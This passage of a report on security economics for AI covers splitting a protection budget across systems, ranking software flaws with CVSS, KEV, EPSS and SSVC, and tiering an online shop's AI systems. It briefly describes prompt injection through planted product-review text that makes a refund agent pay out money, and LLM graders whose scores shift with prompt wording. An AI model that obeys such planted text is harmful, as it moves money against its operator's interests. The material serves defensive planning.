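which gives *W* = 3.75. The refund agent gets 0.625 and the records assistant 0.375. No other split does better, because bringing the worst case below 3.75 would take more than 0.625 for the refund agent and more than 0.375 for the records assistant, and the team has only one unit.

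The table compares this with three other ways to divide the unit.

| Split | Refund agent | Records assistant | Forecasts | Descriptions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (0.25 each) | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Everything on the refund agent | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| In proportion to value (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) | 5 | 4.2 | 2.55 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Best (0.625, 0.375, 0, 0) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3 | 1 | 3.75 |

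The worst case under the equal split is twice as bad as under the best one, because the equal split puts half the protection on two systems that an attacker would ignore anyway. The best split leaves the forecasts unprotected, since an attacker would gain only 3 from taking them and could expect 3.75 elsewhere. Moving 0.01 of the protection from the refund agent to the forecasts would raise the worst case to 3.85 without making anyone safer.

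The team should start protecting the forecasts once it has more than 1.2 units of protection. At 1.2 units, the expected damage on the two leading systems falls to 3, and any further protection should be shared among three systems. The description tool gets its first share only above 2.4 units. A system that a team rightly leaves unprotected this year may therefore need protection next year, even if the system hasn't changed.

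The best split also depends on how attackers choose their targets. If they struck the four systems at random, putting all the protection on the refund agent would give the lowest average damage (2.5, compared with 2.875 for the split that is best in the game). In practice, protection often can't be divided between systems. A team with one monitoring tool that can cover only one system at a time faces a worst case of 6, unless it can move the tool around unpredictably.

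### What happens if the values are wrong

The shop has to estimate the four values, and its estimates may be poor. Suppose the sales forecasts are worth 8 instead of 3 because they also reveal suppliers' confidential prices. The split that looked best leaves the forecasts unprotected, so an attacker who knows their true value takes the full 8. An equal split would have limited the worst-case loss to 7.5, and with the right values the team could have limited it to about 5.1.

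Overestimates do less harm. If the refund agent is really worth 8 instead of 10, the original split has a worst case of 3.75, compared with about 3.4 for the best possible split. The serious mistake is to give no protection to a system that is worth more than the team believed. In this example, the forecasts become the most attractive target once their true value exceeds 3.75, only a quarter more than the estimate.

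A team that is unsure of a target's value can plan for the highest plausible one. If the forecasts might be worth anything from 3 to 8, a split of about 0.49, 0.15, 0.36 and 0 keeps the worst case at 5.1 throughout that range. The team gives up the chance of a worst case of 3.75 to rule out one of 8.

A system's assigned value can also be wrong because of its connections to other systems. *Economics* distinguishes defences that are only as strong as their weakest link, such as a flood wall where each family maintains a section, from those whose strength is the sum of everyone's efforts. The four systems in the game are separate, so a break-in at one does not affect the others. But if the description tool shares a login with the refund agent, an attacker who breaks into the tool can reach the refunds, so the tool's true value is 10, not 1. Leaving it unprotected then exposes the shop to the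 full loss of 10. If the team knew about the shared login and divided its protection accordingly, the worst case would be about 5.5. Giving the tool its own login, with no access to refunds, brings the worst case back to 3.75.

### How much to spend in total

So far the budget has been fixed. The usual starting point for deciding how large it should be is a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. It considers one system, with a probability *v* of a successful attack if the firm spends nothing and a loss *L* if the attack succeeds. Spending *z* lowers the probability to *S*(*z*). The firm wants to minimise the total

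*z* + *S*(*z*) × *L*,

so it should keep spending until another pound reduces the expected loss by exactly a pound. Gordon and Loeb found that this best amount never exceeds *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the loss the firm would expect without protection (*e* is about 2.718).

The bound needs more than the ordinary assumption that each further pound helps less than the one before. Gordon and Loeb proved it for two families of curves. It holds more generally if each further pound cuts the remaining probability by a percentage that never rises. At the best amount, the last pound cuts it by a fraction 1/(*SL*), and every earlier pound cut it by at least as much, so

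ln(*v*/*S*) ≥ *z*/(*SL*), and therefore *z* ≤ *SL* × ln(*v*/*S*).

The right-hand side is largest when *S* = *v*/*e*, where it equals *vL*/*e*.

Real products may not meet this condition. In an earlier example, a £20,000 defence cut the yearly chance of a £500,000 loss from 10% to 4%. The expected loss without it is £50,000, and 37% of that is about £18,400, so the defence costs more than the bound. It is still worth buying, because it reduces the expected loss by £30,000. If the shop could buy any amount of protection, on a smooth curve through the same two points, it would stop at about £18,100, but it can't do that if the supplier sells only the whole package. A firm that treats 37% as a strict limit may therefore turn down defences that would pay for themselves. Even when the condition holds, 37% is only a maximum and the best amount can be zero, so a firm that aims for 37% may spend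 far too much.

In one of the two families, the most vulnerable system isn't always the best place to spend. This family has *S*(*z*) = *v*^(1 + *αz*), where *α* measures how productive the spending is. The first pound reduces the expected loss by *αL* × *v* × ln(1/*v*). If *αL* is 10, that pound saves 78p when *v* is 2%, £3.47 when *v* is 50%, and 49p when *v* is 95%. The firm should protect the 50% system and spend nothing on the other two. A model that almost any attacker can fool may be like the 95% system, in which case the shop would do better to reduce *L*, for example by capping refunds, than to buy another filter.

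*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. A firm deploys an amount *α* of AI (a different *α* from the one above) and chooses how much to spend on defence, *d*. The expected loss is *λθα*²/(*α* + *d*), where *λθ* combines the AI's capability with the size of the loss from a breach. The best spending is

*d* = *α*(√(*λθ*) − 1) if *λθ* is above 1, and nothing otherwise.

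If *λθ* is 4, each unit of AI needs one unit of defence, and if it is 9, each needs two. Defence should therefore grow with both the number of systems and their capability. But the threshold depends on the assumed shape of the loss, so a firm can't calculate its budget from this formula alone.

Both models treat the attacker as a hazard that does not react to defences. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) note this assumption in Gordon and Loeb's model in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*. In an organisation with 200 systems, an attacker may respond to a well-defended system by moving to another. Calculating the Gordon–Loeb budget for each system separately can therefore put money in the wrong places, even if each calculation is correct by itself.

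### Waiting for attacks and then reacting

All these methods require the team to know its values and probabilities in advance. The team could instead wait to see what attackers do and respond. Barth and colleagues prove that a careful version of this approach can do almost as well as the best plan made in advance, though many security experts dismiss it as chasing the last incident.

One model represents a company as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as getting from a web server to the database behind it. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and each pound spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker. At the start, the defender knows nothing about the network. After each attack, the defender sees which steps the attacker took and moves some of the budget to them from the others. The defender takes all past attacks into account, so the budget does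 not shift too sharply towards the latest one.

The attacker in this model knows the defender's budget plan and may behave in any way at all. Even so, his average profit approaches what he would make against the best fixed defence designed with full knowledge of the network. With *E* steps, *T* attacks and a budget of *B*, the gap is at most

*B*√(ln *E* / 2*T*) + *B*(ln *E* + *k*)/*T*,

where *k* depends on how hard the steps are to defend. If there are 50 steps and *k* is 1, the gap is at most 56% of the budget after 20 attacks and 5% after 1,000. The guarantee is therefore strong for a company that faces a steady stream of small frauds, and weak for one that faces a serious attack every few years.

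Reacting to attacks can even work better than planning for them when the planner's information is poor. Suppose 200 systems look alike but only one contains something attackers want. A planner who can't tell which one it is has to give each system 1/200 of the budget. The attacker's return is then 200 times what it would be if the planner knew which system to protect. A defender who reacts will soon see where the attacks go and move the budget there.

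Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's "iterated weakest link" model is also based on attackers' tendency to return to the easiest route. In each round, the attacker exploits the weakest point, and the defender, who is unsure in advance which point that is, can fix it afterwards. Waiting may be cheaper than fixing every point in advance. In an invented example, a shop has ten possible weak points, and each costs £20,000 to fix. Only three are weak enough to be worth attacking, but the security team doesn't know which. Fixing all ten costs £200,000. If each attack does £30,000 of damage, waiting for three attacks and fixing the points they reveal costs 3 × (£30,000 + £20,000) = £150,000.

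Acting early becomes cheaper than waiting when an attack does more than about £47,000 of damage. It is also cheaper if fixing a running system costs £40,000 instead of £20,000, which raises the cost of waiting to £210,000. Better information favours acting early too, because a team that could identify the three weak points would fix them for £60,000 and suffer no attacks. Threat research and testing are valuable partly for this reason. *Economics* calls the resulting pattern low-hanging fruit, where criminals guess just enough weak passwords to replace the email accounts they have lost.

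Barth and colleagues' result requires a company that can survive a number of attacks and move its budget without penalty. They also assume that the defender can see the attacks. Many machine learning teams would not see them, since the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed did not monitor for attacks. Budgets can also be hard to move. A company can reassign an engineer from firewalls to databases fairly easily, but an engineer who has never studied attacks on models can't take over the refund agent's defence in a week.

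The defender's speed also matters. Organisations in Verizon's data typically took weeks to repair flaws that attackers were already using, and more attackers can start using the same flaws within days. A defender who reacts that slowly may be attacked through the same flaw several times before fixing it.

Waiting fails if the first loss is one the company can't recover from, because, as Barth and colleagues acknowledge, there is no next round in which to use what the defender has learned. If an attack on one of the shop's ten weak points would do £2 million of damage, the shop should pay £200,000 to fix all ten. Some losses are permanent whatever their size. The shop can reclaim a wrongful refund, but it can't make a thief forget its customers' medical details or delete his copy of a trained model.

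Small losses can become a catastrophe if they happen together, for instance because 120 of the shop's systems use the same base model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper on banks, shows that the risk from a shared model does not shrink as a firm adds more agents. Before deciding to wait, a team should therefore ask whether it could survive the same attack on every similar system.

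### Prevention, detection and repair

A team that knows which system to protect must still decide how much to invest in making attacks less likely to succeed and how much in limiting the damage when they do. Majumdar and Chavan study this decision as a Stackelberg game. The defender first decides how much to invest in proactive discovery, which finds weaknesses before attackers do, and in reactive repair, which ends a successful attack sooner. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching for weaknesses. Depending on the costs, the defender's best choice is to invest in both, only one, or neither.

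A shop can deter an attack on its AI agent either by noticing and repairing the damage faster or by making the attack less likely to succeed. Suppose a criminal can make £1,000 a day from the hijacked agent, and an attempt costs him £3,000 and has a 20% chance of success. If the shop takes 30 days to notice and repair the damage, he expects to earn £6,000 and goes ahead. Cutting the 30 days to 10 would reduce his expected earnings to £2,000, while cutting his chance of success to 5% instead would reduce them to £1,500. Both amounts are less than the attempt costs him, so either measure would deter him and the shop can choose the cheaper one.

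The numerical experiments in *Defensive Sufficiency* show that faster repair can shorten a break-in without making it any less likely. This helps against an attacker who profits from using a company's computers for months, but not against one who profits by copying the customer database in the first hour. Deterring every attack may also cost more than the damage those attacks would do, in which case a company can rationally choose a budget that leaves some attacks profitable.

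Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, are much stricter about irreversible harm. They prove that no amount of detection can make up for missing prevention when an agent can do something that nobody can undo. The proof assumes that review can't stop the action in time, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. A team has to work out which of its agents' actions are both impossible to undo and too fast for review to stop. A refund that leaves the bank immediately is one example, but if the payment provider holds the refund for a day, a person has time to cancel it.

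Their paper also treats prevention as longer-lasting than detection. If the shop removes an agent's ability to send money abroad, no future attacker can use it, however capable. A detector has to keep up as attackers improve, which agrees with the experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, where a stronger attacking model made the same defenders look far weaker. A good detector may also push attackers towards the irreversible actions that it can't stop. The size of these effects is unknown because the paper's numbers are only illustrative. Unlike detection, removing abilities makes an agent less useful to honest customers, for example when it can't pay refunds.

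### Letting a language model choose the controls

Experts who can make these decisions are scarce, so companies may be tempted to ask a language model. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested how well ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok make them. They drew up seven attack graphs, which map the steps an attacker can take, for attacks such as ransomware, a hacked software supplier and payment card theft. Each graph had between 6 and 30 nodes. Each model had to choose security controls within a budget. The smallest graph was tested at three budget levels and the others at four, which made 27 cases.

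The goal was to minimise the attacker's chance of success on his best route. This is harder than buying the strongest controls. Suppose an attacker can reach a shop's payment tool through product reviews or through a supplier's connector, and nothing yet stops him on either route. Two controls are available for the reviews, one that stops 80% of attacks and one that stops 70%. The only control for the connector stops 30%. The shop can afford two controls. If it buys the two strongest, attacks through the reviews succeed only 6% of the time, but the attacker can use the connector and always succeed. If it buys the 80% control and the 30% one, his best route is still the connector, but it works only 70% of the time.

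Malacaria and Zhang compared the models with an exact solver for the game and with two simple rules. Under one rule, the defender bought the most effective controls first, and under the other, those that applied to the most steps. The models came close to the solver on the four smaller cases, but there was a clear gap on the larger ones. The simple rules were less consistent than the models throughout.

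The researchers also had a panel of four language models grade all the plans, without knowing who had made them, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent):

| Plan | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Exact solver | 4.82 |
| Gemini | 4.63 |
| Grok | 4.56 |
| ChatGPT | 4.51 |
| Claude | 4.29 |
| Controls that apply to the most steps | 3.91 |
| Most effective controls first | 3.55 |
| Deliberately poor plan | 1.76 |

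These grades are a poor guide to which model plans best. Claude's plans had the lowest calculated risk of the four, yet the panel gave them the lowest grades. On the large graphs, Claude often chose controls that looked weak individually but worked well together, and the graders seem to have missed this. The correlation between a plan's calculated risk and its grade was −0.87 on the smallest graph, where −1 would be perfect agreement, and only −0.27 on the largest. So a company that asks one model to check another's plan would get the least reliable advice on its most complicated systems.

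The panel's grades also depended on the wording of the request. When the researchers removed the instruction to judge plans by how much they reduced risk, the panel gave Gemini's plans a slightly higher average grade than the solver's. Calling a poor plan "optimal" also made its grade much higher. In a real company, such a label might come from a supplier's brochure or the manager who wrote the plan.

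The solver's plans are optimal only for the numbers that Malacaria and Zhang assumed, because nobody can observe exactly how well each control works. The models received only ratings of high, medium or low instead of those numbers, so their test was harder than the solver's. The panel used models such as ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

A company that has already drawn the graph and estimated the numbers has little reason to let a language model make the final choice. The solver took a few seconds for each of these cases, while the models usually took several minutes. A solver of this kind can typically handle a graph with 20,000 nodes in less than four minutes. The models were more useful when the researchers asked them to write their own solvers. These programs set up the problem correctly and found optimal plans, although they struggled with large graphs.

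## Deciding which flaws to fix first

Suppose the online shop's security team knows of 1,000 flaws in its software and has time to fix 100. Four public aids can help it choose: a severity score (CVSS), a list of flaws that attackers have already used (KEV), an estimated probability of attack (EPSS) and a decision tree (SSVC). Their public data cover only flaws with a CVE identifier. Most of these flaws are in ordinary software, including the frameworks and servers that AI systems run on. The aids are much less useful for the weaknesses that models learn.

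### What goes into each aid and what comes out

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complicated the attack is, which privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. The analyst also records whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component, and how badly an attack would harm the secrecy, correctness and availability of data and services. A fixed formula turns these eight answers into a "base score" with one decimal place.

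The CVSS base score doesn't change when someone attacks the flaw or publishes code for attacking it. Different analysts also score the same flaw differently. CERT/CC (2022), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, objects to the formula because it does arithmetic on rankings such as "low" and "high" without a good reason. CVSS has optional additions for current threats and for a firm's own circumstances. Its maintainers warn against ranking flaws by the base score alone, but many teams do.

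CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue when it has evidence that attackers have used it, and gives US federal agencies a deadline for dealing with it. Other organisations can use the list for free. Attackers may also be using flaws that are not on the list, and an entry's date is when CISA listed the flaw, not when attacks began. VulnCheck keeps a longer list of 4,599 flaws, including CISA's entries, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

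The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), itself a machine learning system, estimates the probability that network sensors will record an attack on a flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which draws on 6.4 million records of attacks, mostly from these sensors. For each CVE, the model takes 1,477 inputs, including the flaw's age, the maker of the software, words in the description and whether anyone has published attack code. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes new scores every day.

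An EPSS score of 5% is the chance that someone will try to exploit the flaw somewhere in the next 30 days, not the chance that the shop will be attacked. Any recorded attempt counts, even a failed one against a machine that doesn't have the flaw. The chance over a year can be much higher. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) extends the forecast to a full year by assuming that the score stays constant, which would turn 5% into about 46% (1 − 0.95^(365/30)), but real scores can change a great deal within weeks.

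EPSS can learn only from attacks that its sources record. CERT/CC estimated in 2022 that the sensors had signatures (patterns used to recognise attacks) for only about 10% of CVEs. The fourth version added data on malware and on attacks detected on individual machines, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Empirical Security now generates the scores that FIRST publishes, according to its *EPSS Models*, so security teams that use EPSS depend on a single producer.

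Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree in which the team answers a few questions about a flaw and follows the branches to an action. CISA publishes answers to three questions for the flaws it assesses: whether anyone has shown that an attack works or attackers are already using the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control of the flawed component. The team adds what only it can know, such as how much the business depends on the affected machine. A shop's tree might lead to "fix today" if attackers are using a flaw on a machine that handles payments, "fix this week" if the machine is unimportant, and "wait for the next routine update" if nobody has shown that an attack works.

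An action is easier to follow than a number, but someone has to answer the questions that lead to it. *FORGE* (2026) cites research in which language models tried to answer them and agreed poorly with experts. CISA's three questions also allow only 12 combinations of answers (3 × 2 × 2), so a team with thousands of flaws still has to rank those that share the same answers.

### Coverage and efficiency

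If attackers will use 50 of the shop's 1,000 flaws, 100 repairs chosen at random will include about 5 of those 50. That is 10% coverage (5 of the 50 dangerous flaws) and 5% efficiency (5 of the 100 repairs). A ranking with 40% efficiency would catch 40 of them, which is 80% coverage for the same amount of work. With *k* repairs and *P* dangerous flaws,

coverage = efficiency × *k* / *P*.

Even a perfect ranking would have only 50% efficiency here, because the team fixes twice as many flaws as attackers will use. If the team could make only 20 repairs, a perfect ranking would reach 100% efficiency but only 40% coverage. A fair comparison of two methods must therefore hold either the number of repairs or coverage constant.

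EPSS's developers have published both kinds of comparison. The table shows their results, where effort is the share of all published flaws a team would have to fix.

| Rule | Data | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or higher | December 2022 | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 3, same effort | December 2022 | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS version 3, score of 36% or higher | December 2022 | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
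| Every flaw in KEV | December 2022 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| CVSS score of 7 or higher | March 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS version 4, similar coverage | March 2025 | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher isn't very selective. This rule catches three-quarters of the flaws that attackers use, while fixing a random half of all flaws would catch about half of them. With EPSS, a team can match the CVSS rule's coverage with about an eighth of the work.

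KEV's 5.9% coverage looks worse than it is. The sensors recorded attacks on almost 8,000 different flaws that month, while KEV had only 866 entries, so its coverage could not have exceeded about 11% even if attackers had used every flaw on the list. The comparison also counts attempts that could not have done any damage.

The test also favours EPSS by including flaws of all ages. Attackers had probably used many of them in previous months, which makes their use in December easier to predict. A security team often has to decide about new flaws that have no such history.

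### An independent test on new flaws

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested the rankings on new flaws. They reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores each flaw had 30 days after its publication and excluded flaws already in KEV. They then took the top 5% under each method and counted how many entered KEV in the next 180 days.

| | Flaws published from 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Flaws published from January to March 2026 |
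|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later entered KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Expected from a random choice | 2 | about 0.6 |

In the 2025 data, EPSS had 40% coverage, more than three times that of CVSS. Its efficiency was only 0.83%, far below the figures its makers reported, mainly because so few flaws are added to KEV. Efficiency figures can't be compared across studies that define a dangerous flaw differently.

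The 2026 result is too close to show whether CVSS or EPSS did better. CVSS scores have only one decimal place, so thousands of flaws share the same score. In both periods, the cutoff for the top 5% fell among flaws scored 9.8, and the researchers filled the remaining places with the oldest of them. In the 2026 data, these flaws took 589 of the 758 places. CVSS would catch between 1 and 5 of the 11, depending on which tied flaws a team picks. In 2025, the best choice of tied flaws would have caught 9, still fewer than EPSS caught.

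A flaw's CVSS score can also depend on who assigned it. One flaw was published on 19 December 2025. A week later, it had a score of 9.9 from an organisation other than NIST, and both methods selected it. By day 30, NIST had scored it 8.8, and it dropped off the CVSS list. Its EPSS score had meanwhile risen from 3.5% to 63.8%, and in March it entered KEV. Most of the CVSS scores in the test came from organisations other than NIST, which no longer routinely adds its own. Without those outside scores, CVSS would have caught only one flaw in 2025 and none in 2026.

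The two lists for 2025 had only 268 flaws in common, and 21 of the 40 flaws that later entered KEV were on neither, so a team that relied on either ranking at this budget would miss most of them. The test used EPSS version 4, which version 5 replaced in June 2026. On the makers' own measure of ranking quality, where a perfect model would score 1, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

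### One AI software flaw through all four aids

LiteLLM is an open-source proxy that passes a company's requests to models from different suppliers. It stores the access keys for those suppliers, which makes it a valuable target. In spring 2026, researchers disclosed an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks a caller's own key. An attacker without a valid key could use the flaw to read the database and steal the credentials in it. Version 1.83.7 fixes the flaw.

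CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM, has a CVSS score of 9.8 on SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-42208* page and 9.3 in Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM to its Known Exploited* (2026). Both scores are critical, but neither sets it apart from other critical flaws. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data for the first three months of 2026, 1,434 flaws had a score of 9.8.

On 8 May, CISA added the flaw to KEV and gave federal agencies until 11 May to deal with it, according to Thrunt's *BerriAI LiteLLM SQL Injection Vulnerability* (2026). CISA's SSVC answers, published the same day and included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), were that attackers were using the flaw, could automate the attack, and gained total control of the component through it. Given those answers, the shop would fix the flaw the same day under the tree described above.

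The EPSS score changed the most, falling from 57% on 8 June to 6% by the end of August. Attackers may have lost interest, or version 5 of the model, which arrived between the two dates, may rate the flaw lower. A team that fixed only flaws above 10% would have put LiteLLM near the top of its list in June and dropped it by September, although an unpatched server was just as easy to break into. A team therefore shouldn't remove a flaw from its list just because the EPSS score falls. Empirical Security's *EPSS* also warns that the effect of a fixed threshold changed between versions 3 and 4.

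In June, CISA listed a second LiteLLM flaw, which had a CVSS score of 8.7 (The Hacker News, 2026). It let any logged-in user run commands on the server through a function for testing MCP servers. A team that fixed only flaws scored 9 or higher would have skipped it. But the flaw affected only versions before 1.83.7, so anyone who had installed that version to fix the first flaw was already protected from it. Teams should therefore consider updates as well as individual flaws when planning their work, because one update may fix several flaws.

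### When attacks begin before the listing

A list of exploited flaws includes a flaw only after attackers have used it, which is too late for some targets. Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, had a flaw that let outsiders run code without logging in. Attackers were exploiting it within 20 hours of its disclosure, and CISA added it to its list on 25 March 2026, a week after the first recorded attempts, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*.

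All four aids were late for the LiteLLM flaw. Paganini reports that attacks began at the end of April, days after the flaw became public. According to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the CVE entry appeared only on 8 May, the same day as the KEV listing. Until then, EPSS had no entry to score, and a team searching by CVE number would have found nothing. A team that followed news about the software it uses could have acted at least a week earlier.

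A late warning is still useful to most organisations. Attackers keep using many flaws for months or years, and the typical organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to repair a KEV flaw. If the shop repairs a flaw two days after CISA lists it, the shop will still be ahead of most other organisations and of any attackers who start later.

In Martinuz and Ceravolo's two groups, 176 flaws entered KEV within about seven months of publication. CISA had listed 97 of them (55%) by the end of the first week and 125 (71%) by day 30. A team that checks KEV every day would see most of them soon after publication, which leaves little time for prediction. EPSS is most useful for the 51 listed after day 30, of which it caught 19.

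To cover the first hours, the shop can install security updates as soon as they appear, without waiting for a score, for any software that is reachable from the internet and needs no login. It can also put that software behind a login or on an internal network, so that fewer attackers can reach the next flaw. Past attacks help to identify which software to treat this way. CISA listed another Langflow flaw in August, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026). Langflow and LiteLLM have therefore each had at least two flaws under attack in one year.

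Koch adds that teams should consider how attackers might combine flaws. His example is Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a user with few rights take over the whole machine. Attackers cannot exploit Copy Fail alone over the internet. But an attacker who has hijacked an agent that can run commands could use it to take over everything else on an unpatched machine. A team that assesses each flaw separately may underestimate how dangerous both are.

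Boyer advises in IT Brew that companies first fix flaws that attackers are already using and that affect systems the company has. To do this, the security team needs an accurate inventory of those systems, including the versions of AI frameworks that developers have installed themselves.

### Flaws in the model itself

Prompt injection weaknesses normally get no CVE, so KEV and EPSS have no entries for them. Network sensors also have no fixed pattern to look for, because attackers can reword their text until it works.

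In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if learned weaknesses did get CVEs. They followed two imagined cases from discovery to repair. One CVE was for gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, because attackers can make classifiers trained this way misclassify inputs. The other was for particular trained models, because researchers had printed a pattern on a T-shirt that hid its wearer from two widely available object detectors.

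CVSS was little help in either case. It scores a flaw by its reasonable worst case, but developers can use the same algorithm in a photo album or a self-driving car. An attacker may be able to reach the model over a network, without a login or any action by a user, and in the worst case the car crashes. This gives the maximum score of 10.0, even if the attacker learns no secrets. Most flaws in trained models would also score above 9. A team with 50 such findings would rate them all critical and still not know which to fix first. Spring and colleagues suspected that the problem was CVSS itself, which also works poorly for medical devices and robots.

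The affected systems would also be hard to find. A scanner can recognise the version of a web server and look up its flaws, but products rarely reveal which algorithm or model they contain. A CVE might therefore exist for years without anyone linking it to a running system.

Even if a team found the systems, it would have no patch to install. Many organisations require staff to fix known CVEs by a deadline, but staff couldn't meet it for a weakness with no known fix. At the time, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every model would have been released with open CVEs. The best available response was to change the model's surroundings. For the T-shirt, a site could use infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern, or require staff to wear uniforms. The main advantage of giving CVEs to individual models is that they can include advice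 this specific, which a CVE for gradient descent could not.

The researchers found that the CVE rules of the time would have allowed an entry for gradient descent, but several analysts at CERT/CC thought it belonged in a catalogue of general types of weakness. The paper leaves the question open. A flaw in a model had been registered before, as CVE-2019-8760, which affected Apple's Face ID login. Apple fixed it in 2019 by improving the models. It could do this because it controlled both the models and the devices, whereas the shop can't retrain the model it rents.

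Newer schemes are designed to rate AI flaws directly. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, has developed AIVSS, which starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for features of an agent such as its autonomy and access to tools. Microsoft has severity classes for flaws in AI systems, based on what an attacker can achieve and how much a user must do for the attack to work. These factors are sensible, but no published study seems to have compared either scheme's ratings with later attacks, as researchers have done for EPSS. Such a study would need dated records of attacks on models, and these are scarce.

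A simpler test would be whether two people using the same scheme give a flaw the same rating, and whether one person rates it the same way twice. Shostack + Friends' *Focus on high priority threats* proposes such tests for methods of ranking threats. The post also warns that priorities depend on whose losses count. Much academic research on language models has focused on model theft, which matters to the companies that train them but much less to a business that rents one.

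Spring and colleagues thought SSVC would be easier to adapt to machine learning than CVSS. Spring helped to create SSVC, so he isn't a neutral judge, but its questions work without a CVE or a patch. Suppose the shop's own testers plant instructions in a review that make the refund agent pay out money. Their test proves that the attack works, an attacker could automate it by posting reviews with a script, and the agent controls payments. The tree could then lead to "restrict today", and the team would stop the agent from reading reviews or have a person approve each refund. If the same text only made a product chatbot recommend the wrong kettle, the finding could wait.

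## Deciding which systems get the most protection

A team also has to decide how well to guard each system before anyone finds a flaw in it. To calculate the best split of protection, as in the game with four systems, the shop would need a reliable estimate of the possible loss for each of its 200 systems. Organisations usually take a rougher approach called tiering, in which they sort systems into a few groups by how much harm each could do and set required controls for each group.

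### How banks rank their models

Banks are a useful precedent because they used statistical models for decisions such as lending long before language models existed. American banks worked under guidance from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when three federal regulators replaced it with a joint document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Under the new guidance, a bank judges how "material" each model is by its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects business decisions. A bank can measure this by the size of the loan portfolio, for example. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier. Highly material models warrant the most rigorous oversight. For an immaterial model, a bank may do no more than list it, monitor its performance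 and watch for changes that would make it material.

The guidance uses "exposure" to mean losses from wrong or misused outputs, whether or not an attacker causes them, so a model that no outsider can reach may still rank at the top. A security team can borrow this ranking by consequences, but it also has to consider who can get at the system.

The guidance is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and agents, so if the shop were a bank, the guidance would apply to its fraud model but not to its refund agent. The CNA report *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* says that by June examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening.

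On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, published a framework for supervising generative AI and agents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the framework's four illustrative tiers. The lowest tier contains tools that people fully control and that handle no sensitive data. The highest contains critical systems that act partly or fully by themselves and can seriously affect consumers or finances. Examiners may consider whether a system's actions can be reversed, how much it does without a person, what it has permission to do, and how sensitive its data is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text.

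The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners and does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The framework has no scoring formula and no fixed list of controls for each tier, so each bank has to work those out for itself.

### Sorting three systems into tiers

The shop could start by giving each system 1 to 3 points on three questions:

- Harm: would an attack cause a small nuisance (1), a loss the shop can absorb (2), or a loss that is very large or hard to reverse (3)?
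- Exposure to outsiders: does the system take only the shop's own data (1), read some text from outsiders (2), or let anyone send it input directly (3)?
- Access: does it handle only public information (1), read confidential data (2), or move money, send messages or change records (3)?

A total of 8 or 9 puts a system in the top tier, 5 to 7 in the middle and 3 or 4 at the bottom.

| System | Harm | Exposure | Access | Total | Tier |
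|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Top |
| Sales forecasts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Middle |
| Product description tool | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Bottom |

The refund agent answers anyone who opens the chat window and can pay out money that the shop may struggle to recover. A bad sales forecast could fill the warehouse with unsold kettles, but outsiders cannot give the forecasting model any data. Someone could tamper with the supplier product sheets that the description tool reads, but the tool only writes drafts, which an employee checks.

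The shop then decides what each tier requires. Among the controls for agents in the OCC's framework are limits on how often an agent may act, switches that stop it, and fallback procedures that staff have tested. A small firm might divide the work like this:

| Tier | Required controls |
|---|---|
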